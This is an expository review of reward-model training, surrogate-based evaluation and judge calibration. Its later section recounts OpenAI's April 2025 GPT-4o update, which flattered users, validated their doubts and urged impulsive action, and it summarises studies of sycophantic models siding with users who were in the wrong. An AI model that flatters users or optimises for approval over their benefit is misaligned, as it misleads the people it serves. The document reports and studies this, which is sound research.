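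Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, first trained judges on HelpSteer3 alone and found that rewarding critiques that matched the annotators' reasons made the verdicts more accurate. They then combined HelpSteer3 with datasets that have only labels. Judges rewarded for critiques on the records with human reasons, and only for verdicts on the rest, did worse than judges trained without the reasons. The researchers attribute this to the inconsistent rewards. They then trained a helper model to predict how well a critique would have matched a human one, and used its predictions as rewards on the records without human reasons. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was then 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without any reward for critiques.

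That gain did not hold up when another team tested the method, called RM-NLHF. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 with reasons. They trained two language models with each method and averaged the results over seven benchmarks:

| | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Matching human reasons, on the 12,000 records that have them | 65.9% | 66.6% |
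| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The result in the second row is less disappointing given that the method used only a fifth of the data. RM-NLHF used all of it and made almost no difference.

EnGRICH keeps more of what the reasons contain. It uses human critiques to train a helper model that can write, for any pair of responses, a checklist of points a good critique should cover. If the judge's critique gets m points right, omits u and gets e wrong, its score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e). If all of the judge's attempts reach the wrong verdict, the judge gets the checklist and a list of its mistakes as a hint for another try.

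When Li, Wang and colleagues used checklists only on the HelpSteer3 records, which had human reasons, the Gemma model averaged 67.4%, the same as with labels alone. In both this study and the previous one, when only some of the records had human reasons, the reasons raised accuracy only after a model extended them to the rest.

### Borrowing reasons from another group

EnGRICH learned its checklists from HelpSteer3's annotators and applied them to labels from several other datasets, including Anthropic's, where the labellers' aim also influenced their choices. This improved average accuracy, but it doesn't show that the checklists describe why the other datasets' labellers chose as they did.

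One result suggests that reasons transfer less well than verdicts to other annotators and subjects. In the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, training on reasons helped a judge reproduce more of the HelpSteer3 annotators' points, raising the share from 25% to 37%. For a different group of annotators, who judged creative writing, the share rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Both the people and the subject changed, so it's unclear which mattered more.

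A developer who attaches one group's reasons to another group's labels needs three conditions to hold:

- The reason describes what drove the choice of the person who gave it.
- The people who supplied the labels give that reason the same weight.
- The reasons cover a fair sample of choices, and not only the easy or striking ones.

Suppose a pharmacy's users compare pairs of chatbot answers without giving reasons. In every pair, one answer is both more accurate and warmer in tone, and users choose it 80% of the time. Pharmacists look at the same pairs, prefer the same answers and give accuracy as their reason. That reason correctly describes the pharmacists' choices but not those of the users, who chose based on tone.

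Let a be the weight that users give to accuracy and t the weight they give to tone. Their choices show only that sigmoid(a + t) = 0.80, so a + t is about 1.4. A new version of the chatbot then produces pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer. Users will choose the more accurate one with probability sigmoid(a − t).

| | a | t | Choose the accurate, warm answer in the old pairs | Choose the accurate answer in the new pairs |
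|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the pharmacists' reason implies | 1.4 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Users care about both equally | 0.7 | 0.7 | 80% | 50% |
| Users care only about tone | 0 | 1.4 | 80% | 20% |

All three rows fit the old labels. Borrowed reasons are most useful when the labels can't separate two explanations, and their main danger is that the labels can't be used to check them in those same cases. The pharmacy could find out which row is right by asking a hundred users to judge some of the new pairs.

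The pharmacy might still train for accuracy, since a warm but wrong answer about a dose could hurt someone. It would then be using the pharmacists' reason as evidence about what benefits users, and would need to link reasons to outcomes, as the internet provider did.

Reasons can also mislead when people choose which decisions to explain. Suppose half of all choices depend on accuracy and half on tone. People explain 60% of the choices that depend on accuracy, because an error is easy to point out, but only 20% of those that depend on tone. Of every 100 choices, 30 come with a reason about accuracy and 10 with a reason about tone. Accuracy is the reason given in 75% of the explained choices, so it appears to matter more often than it does.

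HelpSteer3 avoided this problem by requiring a reason for every choice. Asking for reasons on a random sample of choices would also avoid it and would cost less. But processing the reasons can bring the problem back. Wang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 keep concrete points backed by evidence and drop general subjective statements, so a remark that one answer "feels warmer" might be dropped.

### Whether people know why they chose

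People may be wrong even about the reasons for their own preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist.

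Wu ran a similar test with preference labels. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After four of each person's choices, the page asking for an explanation presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. People didn't notice the switch in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, praised it for a detail that the chosen one didn't contain.

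| What the explanation did | Share of the 200 cases |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Described the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the response the person had rejected | 21% |
| Gave only general praise | 35.5% |

Language models sorted the explanations, with a manual check afterwards. The 21% can't be accounts of the real cause, because they cite content from the wrong response. The experiment shows that people can produce a plausible reason without access to the real one, and Wu found that these explanations were no different from genuine ones in length or in the time they took. The 21% figure may not apply to ordinary rationales, because the experiment deceived people and hid the other response, while annotators can often see both as they write.

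A stated reason can still be useful, because it may express a standard that the person sincerely holds, even if something else caused the choice. Suppose someone picks the longer of two answers because of its length, but says that it is clearer. If they would stand by clarity after learning that length had influenced them, a developer has good grounds to train for clarity. Likewise, few of the stocking shoppers would have said that being on the right made a pair better.

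On this view, the first condition for borrowing a reason becomes that the person endorses it on reflection, whether or not it caused the choice. The target also changes, from people's choices to their standards. A reward model trained to follow those standards may predict people's actual choices less well, because it no longer rewards length. Asking for reasons may narrow the gap between standards and choices, since Wang, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who have to explain themselves judge more carefully.

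Written reasons don't always show the standard a person used to choose. More than a third of the explanations in Wu's experiment were remarks like "Good response. I like it", which state no standard. People may also make up standards on the spot. In an earlier study that Wu describes, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions, and participants then defended the opposite of what they had said.

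A developer can test whether an annotator really holds a stated criterion or made it up on the spot. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. They could then judge pairs that test those criteria, such as pairs in which the clearer answer is the shorter one. If someone's choices conflict with their stated criterion, the developer can show them the conflict and ask whether they want to change the criterion or the choices.

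## Automatic scores calibrated to scarce outcome labels

Checking whether annotators stand by their stated criteria takes time, and finding out what later happened to users takes longer. Developers therefore grade most responses automatically, often with another language model as the judge. Such a score is a surrogate, an early measurement that is easy to collect and is used in place of an outcome that is hard to measure or arrives late. Thumbs-up clicks are also surrogates when a developer uses them as a reward.

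Suppose the developer of the mathematics tutor for schools has a judge that scores every explanation from 0 to 100 (J). The outcome that matters is a pupil's mark on a test taken without help (Y), which arrives at the end of term. Last year's records contain both. This term the developer randomly assigned each pupil to one of two new versions, one offering hints and the other full solutions. So far the developer has only the judge's scores.

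### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to join two such datasets. The developer uses last year's records to predict the mark from the score and the prompt:

m(j, x) = E[Y | J = j, X = x].

This prediction is called the surrogate index. The developer then calculates it for every pupil in this term's experiment and compares the averages for the two versions. The internet provider made the same kind of calculation, using engineers' reasons instead of a score.

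Suppose the prompt makes no difference, and last year's pupils averaged 30 marks plus half a mark per point of score. If the hints average 50 points this term and the full solutions average 60, the index predicts 55 marks for hints and 60 for full solutions.

Random assignment makes the comparison of scores fair, but turning scores into marks takes two more conditions. With a star for this term's experiment, they are:

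- Surrogacy: P*(Y | a, j, x) = P*(Y | j, x). Among pupils with the same prompt and score, it makes no difference to the marks which version they used. The score must therefore capture everything about a version that affects the test.
- Comparability: P*(Y | j, x) = P(Y | j, x). Pupils with the same prompt and score do equally well this term and last year, so this is a shared conditional. It also requires overlap, because last year's records can't show what a score of 95 is worth if no explanation received one.

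No record contains both a new version and a mark. Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets cannot contradict the combination of these conditions and random assignment.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in four parts of California, where the long-term outcomes were known. They hid those outcomes in one place, Riverside, and hid who had received the training in the other three. An index built from the first six quarters came close to the nine-year effect measured from Riverside's own records. For employment, its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement, because the index leaves out much of the luck that affects people's later careers. But all four places ran the same programme, so the test is little guide to how the index would do with a new kind of training. They suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term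 results in several studies.

Using an early measurement directly can work much worse than using it to predict the outcome. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index based on more than the first month of data matched the effect on 18-month revenue, but choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months didn't detectably improve on the existing practice. Some companies still use the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on that metric. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls this shortcut an autosurrogate.

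### How a good correlation can reverse a ranking

Suppose the judge gives high scores to full solutions because they are thorough, but they leave pupils less to work out for themselves. At any given judge score, pupils who see full solutions get 15 fewer marks than pupils who see hints.

| | Hints | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Average automatic score | 50 | 60 |
| Average mark predicted by the index | 55 | 60 |
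| Actual average mark | 55 | 45 |

The index ranks the versions in the wrong order, and the developer would lose ten marks per pupil by following it. The score may still predict marks very well. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 within each version, and marks vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 4, the correlation between scores and marks is 0.88 within each version and 0.56 when the developer pools equal numbers of pupils from both. Most of the correlation comes from differences between explanations of the same kind, which matter little for choosing between the two kinds.

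Surrogacy fails in this example, as it did in the field experiment with GPT-4 tutors, where the unrestricted tutor improved performance during practice but lowered it afterwards. A failure of comparability can be less harmful. If this year's test is ten marks harder for everyone, both predictions are ten marks too high, but their order is still correct.

Several surrogates together are often safer than one. Athey and colleagues describe a shop that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. Clicks predict purchases for informative advertisements but not for clickbait, which attracts people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the shop's website would probably reduce the error. The tutor's developer could similarly record how many steps pupils write themselves.

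Surrogacy also fails when a hidden factor affects both the score and the outcome. Pupils' ability could be such a factor, like customers' skill in the internet provider's case. If each extra point predicts half a mark but only 0.2 marks of that come from the explanation, a version that raises scores by ten points will add two marks instead of the predicted five. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative for data with hidden confounders. Researchers can also measure the confounding with an experiment.

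### The Tennessee class-size experiment and New York's school records

Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee, randomly assigned children to small or regular classes, but its data include test scores only through third grade. New York's school records contain class sizes and scores in both third and eighth grade, but children were not randomly assigned to those classes. Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020), in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects*, used both datasets to estimate how small classes affect eighth-grade scores in New York. Unlike the records in the tutor example, New York's records show which treatment each child received.

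The table gives the estimated effect of a small class after adjusting for gender, ethnicity and whether the child received free lunches. The scores appear to be in standard deviations.

| | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Tennessee, third grade | +0.157 |
| New York, third grade | −0.048 |
| New York, eighth grade, uncorrected | −0.074 |
| New York, eighth grade, corrected | +0.061 |

Taken at face value, New York's records suggest that small classes harm children. The contrast with Tennessee could arise because class size has different effects in the two places, or because New York's schools tend to put weaker pupils in small classes. The data fit both explanations, and Athey and colleagues assume the second. In a selection diagram, they leave out the node at third-grade scores.

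Even with that assumption, the third-grade results don't determine the eighth-grade effect. The researchers prove this, and add an assumption they call latent unconfoundedness:

W ⊥ Y₈(w) | X, Y₃(w).

Here W is the type of class, Y₃(w) and Y₈(w) are the scores a child would get in third and eighth grade after being in a class of type w, X is the child's recorded traits, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Consider New York children with the same traits who would get the same third-grade score after a small class. The eighth-grade scores they would get after a small class must have the same distribution whether or not they were in one. The same must hold for regular classes. Unrecorded differences between children may affect both class size and later scores, as long as third-grade scores fully reflect those differences.

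In the linear version, the correction takes three numbers. Among New York children with the same traits and third-grade score, those from small classes scored 0.039 lower in eighth grade. Each extra point in third grade went with an extra 0.640 points in eighth grade. Tennessee supplies the effect on third-grade scores, 0.157, so the estimate is

−0.039 + 0.640 × 0.157 = 0.061.

The second term is needed because comparing children with equal scores is unfair to small classes. Being in a small class has already raised a child's score by 0.157, so without it the child would have scored lower than the regular-class child they are compared with. The correction adds back the effect of this difference by eighth grade, which is about 0.100.

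A surrogate index would have used only the second term, giving an estimate of 0.100. Surrogacy requires the first term to be zero. The standard error of that term is only 0.002, so Athey and colleagues conclude that third-grade scores are not a valid surrogate for eighth-grade scores.

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.018, so the effect is fairly clearly positive if the assumptions hold. The size of the effect depends on which assumption links the two grades. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data for Identification and Estimation* (2022) considers the assumption that confounding biases short-term and long-term results by the same amount. The third-grade bias is −0.048 − 0.157 = −0.205, and subtracting it from the eighth-grade estimate gives +0.131, more than twice the first corrected estimate.

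Latent unconfoundedness would fail if, for example, children from small classes tended to move on to worse middle schools, which would lower their eighth-grade scores but not their third-grade ones. Athey and colleagues also note that the hidden confounder can't have more dimensions than the short-term measure, so one test score can't account for both ability and family circumstances. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) gives conditions under which a more detailed measurement in the experiment is enough when the records contain only a coarse one, such as a routine test score.

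A later version of the study, *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025), estimates that making third-grade classes 25% smaller raises high-school graduation rates by 0.7 percentage points. The research organisation Opportunity Insights notes in its summary that latent unconfoundedness is strictly weaker than the assumptions behind the surrogate index. However, the method needs records of who received the treatment. The tutor's developer could use it to compare hints with full solutions if last year's pupils had chosen between them and the records showed who used which.

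### Causal Judge Evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) apply the surrogate index to language models. They add a few costly labels for each new system to test whether the index still works there.

Their benchmark uses 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each answered by five systems:

- the base system, Llama 3.3 70B
- a clone with the same model and instructions but a different random seed
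- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- the base model with different instructions
- an adversarial system that gives deliberately unhelpful and confusing answers.

GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which was about 16 times as expensive, provided the labels to be predicted. The benchmark therefore shows how well a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores, not human outcomes. Predicting another model's scores may be easier than predicting what happens to people, especially since both models come from OpenAI and may share some biases.

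#### Fitting the calibration curve

Calibration turns a judge's score into the average label for responses with that score. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose the labelled responses form four equal groups, from the lowest judge scores to the highest, with average labels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. The middle two are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.45, which leaves the overall average at 0.475.

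Judges often favour long responses regardless of quality. A second version of the method therefore combines the judge's score and the response's length into a single number before fitting the curve.

Let f be the fitted curve. For a system with n scored responses, m of which also have labels, the estimated average quality is

(1/n) Σ_all f(J, X) + (1/m) Σ_labelled [Y − f(J, X)].

Like the doubly robust estimator, this method adds a correction for prediction errors. The labelled responses are a random sample, so they all get the same weight.

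#### Accuracy and coverage

The researchers repeated the evaluation 50 times for each combination of sample size (500 to about 5,000 prompts) and share of responses with labels (5% to 100%). The table shows averages over all of these runs. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Pairs of systems ranked correctly | Best system identified | Typical error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
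| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 | 0% |
| Calibrated scores | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 | about 95% |
| Calibrated scores, using length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 | about 95% |
| Reweighted old logs | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 | 98% |
| Reweighted old logs, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 | 99% |

Calibration improved the ranking only slightly, because the raw judge already ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful system, which should be easy to rank. With about 5,000 prompts and labels for 5% of the base system's responses, accuracy reached 99%. That setup cost about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything.

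Coverage improves much more. Intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value, because the judge and GPT-5 use the scale differently. Intervals computed as if the calibration curve were exact contained the true value 15 to 52% of the time. Resampling the data and refitting the curve each time raised this to about 95%, because the intervals then included uncertainty about the curve. The coverage and error figures exclude the unhelpful system, but the ranking figures include it.

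#### Why reweighting old logs failed

The successful methods generated new responses from each system and had the judge score them. Reweighting tries to avoid this by using only the base system's logged responses. Each one gets the weight

w = P(new system writes it) / P(old system writes it),

and the weighted average of the scores estimates the new system's quality. In theory this works as long as the old system could have written anything the new one writes.

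In practice the weights become extreme because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. If each of 200 words is 5% more probable under the new system, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If each is 5% less probable, the weight is about 1/28,000. A handful of responses then determines the average. For the three systems that really differed from the base, the effective sample size was about 20 to 35 responses out of 4,961, or less than 1%.

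Landesberg and Narayan stabilised the weights by making them vary smoothly with the judge's score. This gave the logs an effective sample size of more than 80% of their actual size, but the method still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Part of the reason is a lack of overlap between the systems' responses, and more even weights can't supply the missing ones. For each system, the researchers marked out a region containing its most typical 90% of responses. Only 19 to 49% of the base system's responses fell inside the regions of the three systems that differed from it.

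The calculated probabilities were also unreliable. The clone should have received nearly equal weights, since it was the same model with the same instructions, but the effective size of its logs was only 26% of their nominal size before stabilisation. Landesberg and Narayan can't say how much each problem contributed. Adding the logs to newly generated responses didn't help either, with 94.1% of pairs ranked correctly compared with 94.4% without the logs. Landesberg and Narayan think old logs may still be useful for short outputs or very small changes to a system.

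### Testing the calibration on each new system

A curve fitted to one system's responses may be wrong for another's, even when the prompts are identical. The error in a system's estimated average is exactly its average residual:

E*[Y] − E*[f(J, X)] = E*[Y − f(J, X)],

where the star now marks the new system. Landesberg and Narayan therefore label a small random sample of its responses and test whether the average residual is zero. If the system passes, the developer can keep the old curve. If it fails, the developer should either refit the curve with labels from the new system or refuse to report its average quality.

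The clone, the larger model and the model with different instructions all passed. The unhelpful system failed with an average residual of −0.31, meaning its calibrated scores were too high by almost a third of the scale. It was still correctly ranked last, but the method did not report a level for it. Subtracting 0.31 would correct the average but not the scores of individual responses, so Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit. In a separate test on programming problems, where unit tests supplied the correct labels, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

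Calibration can also fail because the new system is better than the old one. The curve applies the old system's P(Y | J) to the new one, but that probability depends on how common helpful responses were in the labelled sample, as with the internet provider's validation sample. A curve fitted to a weaker system will therefore underrate a stronger one, even if the judge makes the same kinds of errors with both.

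The Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids this problem because it carries over the judge's error rates, P(J | Y). Landesberg and Narayan compared the two on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. When the labelled sample had the same balance of winners as the test data, calibration's typical error was 0.004 and Rogan–Gladen's was 0.061, partly because calibration uses the full score while Rogan–Gladen reduces it to a yes or no. When they changed the share of wins in the labelled sample from about 51% to 30% or 70%, calibration was off by 0.14, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007. Calibration therefore seems better when the new system resembles the old one, and Rogan–Gladen when success rates may have changed a lot but the judge's error rates have not.

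#### Opposite errors that cancel out

A zero average residual doesn't guarantee that the scores are right for every group. Suppose that half of the tutor's pupils are beginners and half are advanced, and that the index makes opposite errors for the two groups:

| | Predicted mark | Actual mark | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Advanced pupils | 60 | 70 | +10 |
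| All pupils | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The version passes the test, but in a school where 80% of pupils are beginners, the index predicts an average of 52 marks and the pupils average 46. The developer could also choose the wrong version for beginners. If beginners would average 45 marks with another version and the index predicts this correctly, its prediction for that version will be five marks lower than for the first, although beginners would score five marks higher with it.

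Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this weakness and suggest testing the residuals within subgroups or ranges of the score, which leaves fewer labels for each test. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, as they might on the benchmark's scale, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.02 for the overall average. Splitting those labels into ten groups of ten raises the standard error to about 0.06 for each group. The overall test would easily detect an average error of 0.31, but it would miss one of 0.03 more often than not, so passing it is only weak evidence against a small error.

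#### The test needs outcomes from the new system

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each system, and new ones for each new period or group of users. These labels are easy to collect from GPT-5, which can score any response in seconds. But a school test mark exists only if a pupil has used the new version of the tutor and then taken the test, so the developer can't get more marks by generating more explanations.

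The developer would have to give each version to perhaps a hundred pupils and wait until the end of term before trusting the scores for everyone else. Those pupils would also need to resemble the rest. If struggling pupils skip the test, the residuals come mainly from pupils who did well, and the index may pass when it should fail.

For a quick decision, the developer could use an earlier outcome, such as a short quiz that pupils take without help the next day. The quiz would measure whether pupils can work alone, which the judge's score doesn't, but it is still a surrogate for the final test. The developer also needs to check its relation to the final marks whenever a term ends, ideally for several versions of the tutor. Until the first marks for a new version arrive, the developer can't test surrogacy or comparability for that version and has to assume both.

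## User approval as a reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The tutor's developer has to wait until the end of term for test marks, but a chatbot company can collect a thumbs-up within seconds of an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with a version trained partly on this feedback. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

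### What OpenAI reported

During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models), and whether users like them.

The April update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

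Offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the new version. In hands-on testing, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discourages it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said that launching it was the wrong call.

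OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

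OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment, and it did not publish the weights, say whose judgements each signal was based on, or report an experiment that isolated the cause. The role of the thumbs data is also slightly unclear. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, OpenAI said it already used thumbs feedback to teach its models. Perhaps the clicks had previously entered training in some other way.

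### Rival explanations

At least three faults could have contributed. In the diagrams, A is the response, L is what the user thinks of it, F is whether the user leaves a rating, and Y is whether the user benefits.

```
   Only some users rate

   A ----> L ----> F

   Approval is not benefit

   A ----> agreement ----> L
   |           |
   |           v
   +---------> Y

   The weights are wrong

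   main signal ------+
                     v
   weights ------> reward ----> new model
                     ^
   thumbs signal ----+
```

If users who enjoy flattery click more often than users who dislike it, the clicks will overstate how popular flattery is, just as ratings misled the company whose dissatisfied users rated more often. But even if everyone rated every answer, people might like agreement that does them no good, and approval would then be a poor surrogate for benefit. The middle diagram has no arrow from Y to L because people usually click before they can know whether the answer helped.

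The weights determine how much either problem matters. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal,

and a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the main signal but 0.6 higher on thumbs. Suppose also that w starts at zero and each of three changes adds 0.1 to it. With one change, the flattering answer's total is 0.12 lower than the candid one's, and with two it is 0.04 lower. With all three, it is 0.04 higher, and training starts to favour flattery. Each change would pass a test on its own, and removing any one of them would fix the problem, so no single change would be "the" cause.

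Bad weights can only be part of the explanation, because giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight would do no harm if they measured benefit perfectly. A flawed signal can still be useful at a low weight, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Each explanation calls for different data:

| Possible fault | Data needed | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
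| Only some users rate | Ratings of both versions from a random sample of users, nearly all of whom reply | The sample prefers the old version, although voluntary clicks favour the new one |
| Approval is not benefit | Later outcomes for users who receive one version at random | Users prefer the new version but are no better off, or are worse off |
| The weights are wrong | Models retrained with different weights and different combinations of the changes | Sycophancy rises sharply once the thumbs signal passes a certain weight |

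Only OpenAI could do the retraining, and testing every combination of the three changes would take eight models. The A/B results could help with the question of who rates responses, because the usage data also cover people who never do. OpenAI didn't report those figures separately.

Evidence also suggests that some sycophancy existed before the new reward. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. One of the models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the April update. The thumbs signal may explain why GPT-4o became more sycophantic, but it doesn't explain why so many models were already sycophantic.

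### Why the A/B test could not detect a loss of benefit

An A/B test assigns versions at random, so it shows how each version affects whatever the company measures. OpenAI measured approval and usage. Suppose the results had looked like this:

| | Old version | New version, world 1 | New version, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who approve | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Users who benefit | 60% | 65% | 50% |

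The test shows only the first row, so its results are identical in both worlds, however many users take part. But the company should release the update only in world 1.

Approval is an especially weak test for a model trained on it. A model rewarded for earning thumbs-ups should earn more of them, so a good result mostly confirms that the training worked. In OpenAI's process, only the expert testers noticed a problem, probably because they judged the model by a different standard.

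### Experiments that measured approval and outcomes in the same people

To find out whether the assistants people approve of are also the ones that benefit them, researchers need to assign people to assistants at random, ask them what they think of their assistant, and measure an outcome for the same people.

#### Sycophancy

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. As in the experiments with imagined conflicts, people rated the endorsing version higher but were less willing to repair the relationship after talking to it. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote to the other person, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after an endorsing response, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

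None of these experiments had a neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from endorsement making people stubborn rather than criticism making them contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

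Participants found the sycophantic version more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers think the AI changed the standard participants compared those interactions with. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13.

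This is a small effect on one of many outcomes. The researchers registered the measure in advance as exploratory, and they found no detectable difference in emotional well-being, intellectual humility or how well people felt others understood them. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use. Still, ratings of the conversations would have favoured the sycophantic version, and none of the reported outcomes is a reason to prefer it.

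#### Warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied a related trait, "relationship-seeking" behaviour, for example expressing emotions or claiming personal experiences. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to increase or decrease this behaviour. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or government policy.

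After each conversation, people rated the model from 0 to 100 on three questions. The table compares those ratings with a measure of emotional health taken before and after the four weeks.

| | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
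| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

Helpfulness ratings agreed with the outcome in both comparisons. People liked the relationship-seeking models more but didn't find them more helpful, and the models had no detectable benefit for their emotional health. People also liked the emotional conversations slightly more than the policy ones, but found them less helpful and ended the month in slightly worse emotional health. A developer would have been better informed by asking "Was this helpful?" than "Did you like this?", but a thumbs-up doesn't show which question the user was answering.

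Asking about helpfulness isn't a reliable fix, however. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic version as more helpful too. Perhaps people notice more easily that a friendly manner isn't useful than that pleasing advice is wrong.

#### Personal advice

A third trial found partial agreement between approval and benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They were no more likely than the control group to say that following it had made them feel better, and their well-being was no higher, so both measures indicated that the advice had no special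 benefit.

The two measures also gave similar results for personalisation. Participants given a version with access to their personal details followed its advice more often (78% compared with 74%), valued the advice slightly more when they followed it, and reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up.

This agreement supports thumbs-up rewards less than it appears to, because people judged the advice weeks later, after trying it, and were asked whether it had made them feel better, which is close to asking about the outcome itself. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Training on immediate mood would therefore have steered the model away from difficult subjects for no lasting gain.

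### What has been said about approval since

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing. These measures would help catch a bad model before release, but they don't change what the thumbs signal rewards. OpenAI didn't commit to stop using that signal in either statement.

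Data from Anthropic suggest that the problem isn't confined to one company. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, that users had chosen to rate. A language model flagged those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because users decided which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different response. The flags also mark a risk of harm rather than actual harm, though some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

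Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier response higher, so replacing clicks with a more carefully trained reward model may not be enough. The researchers suggest that training on short-term preferences may be a weakness, but add that some people may want to defer to an AI.

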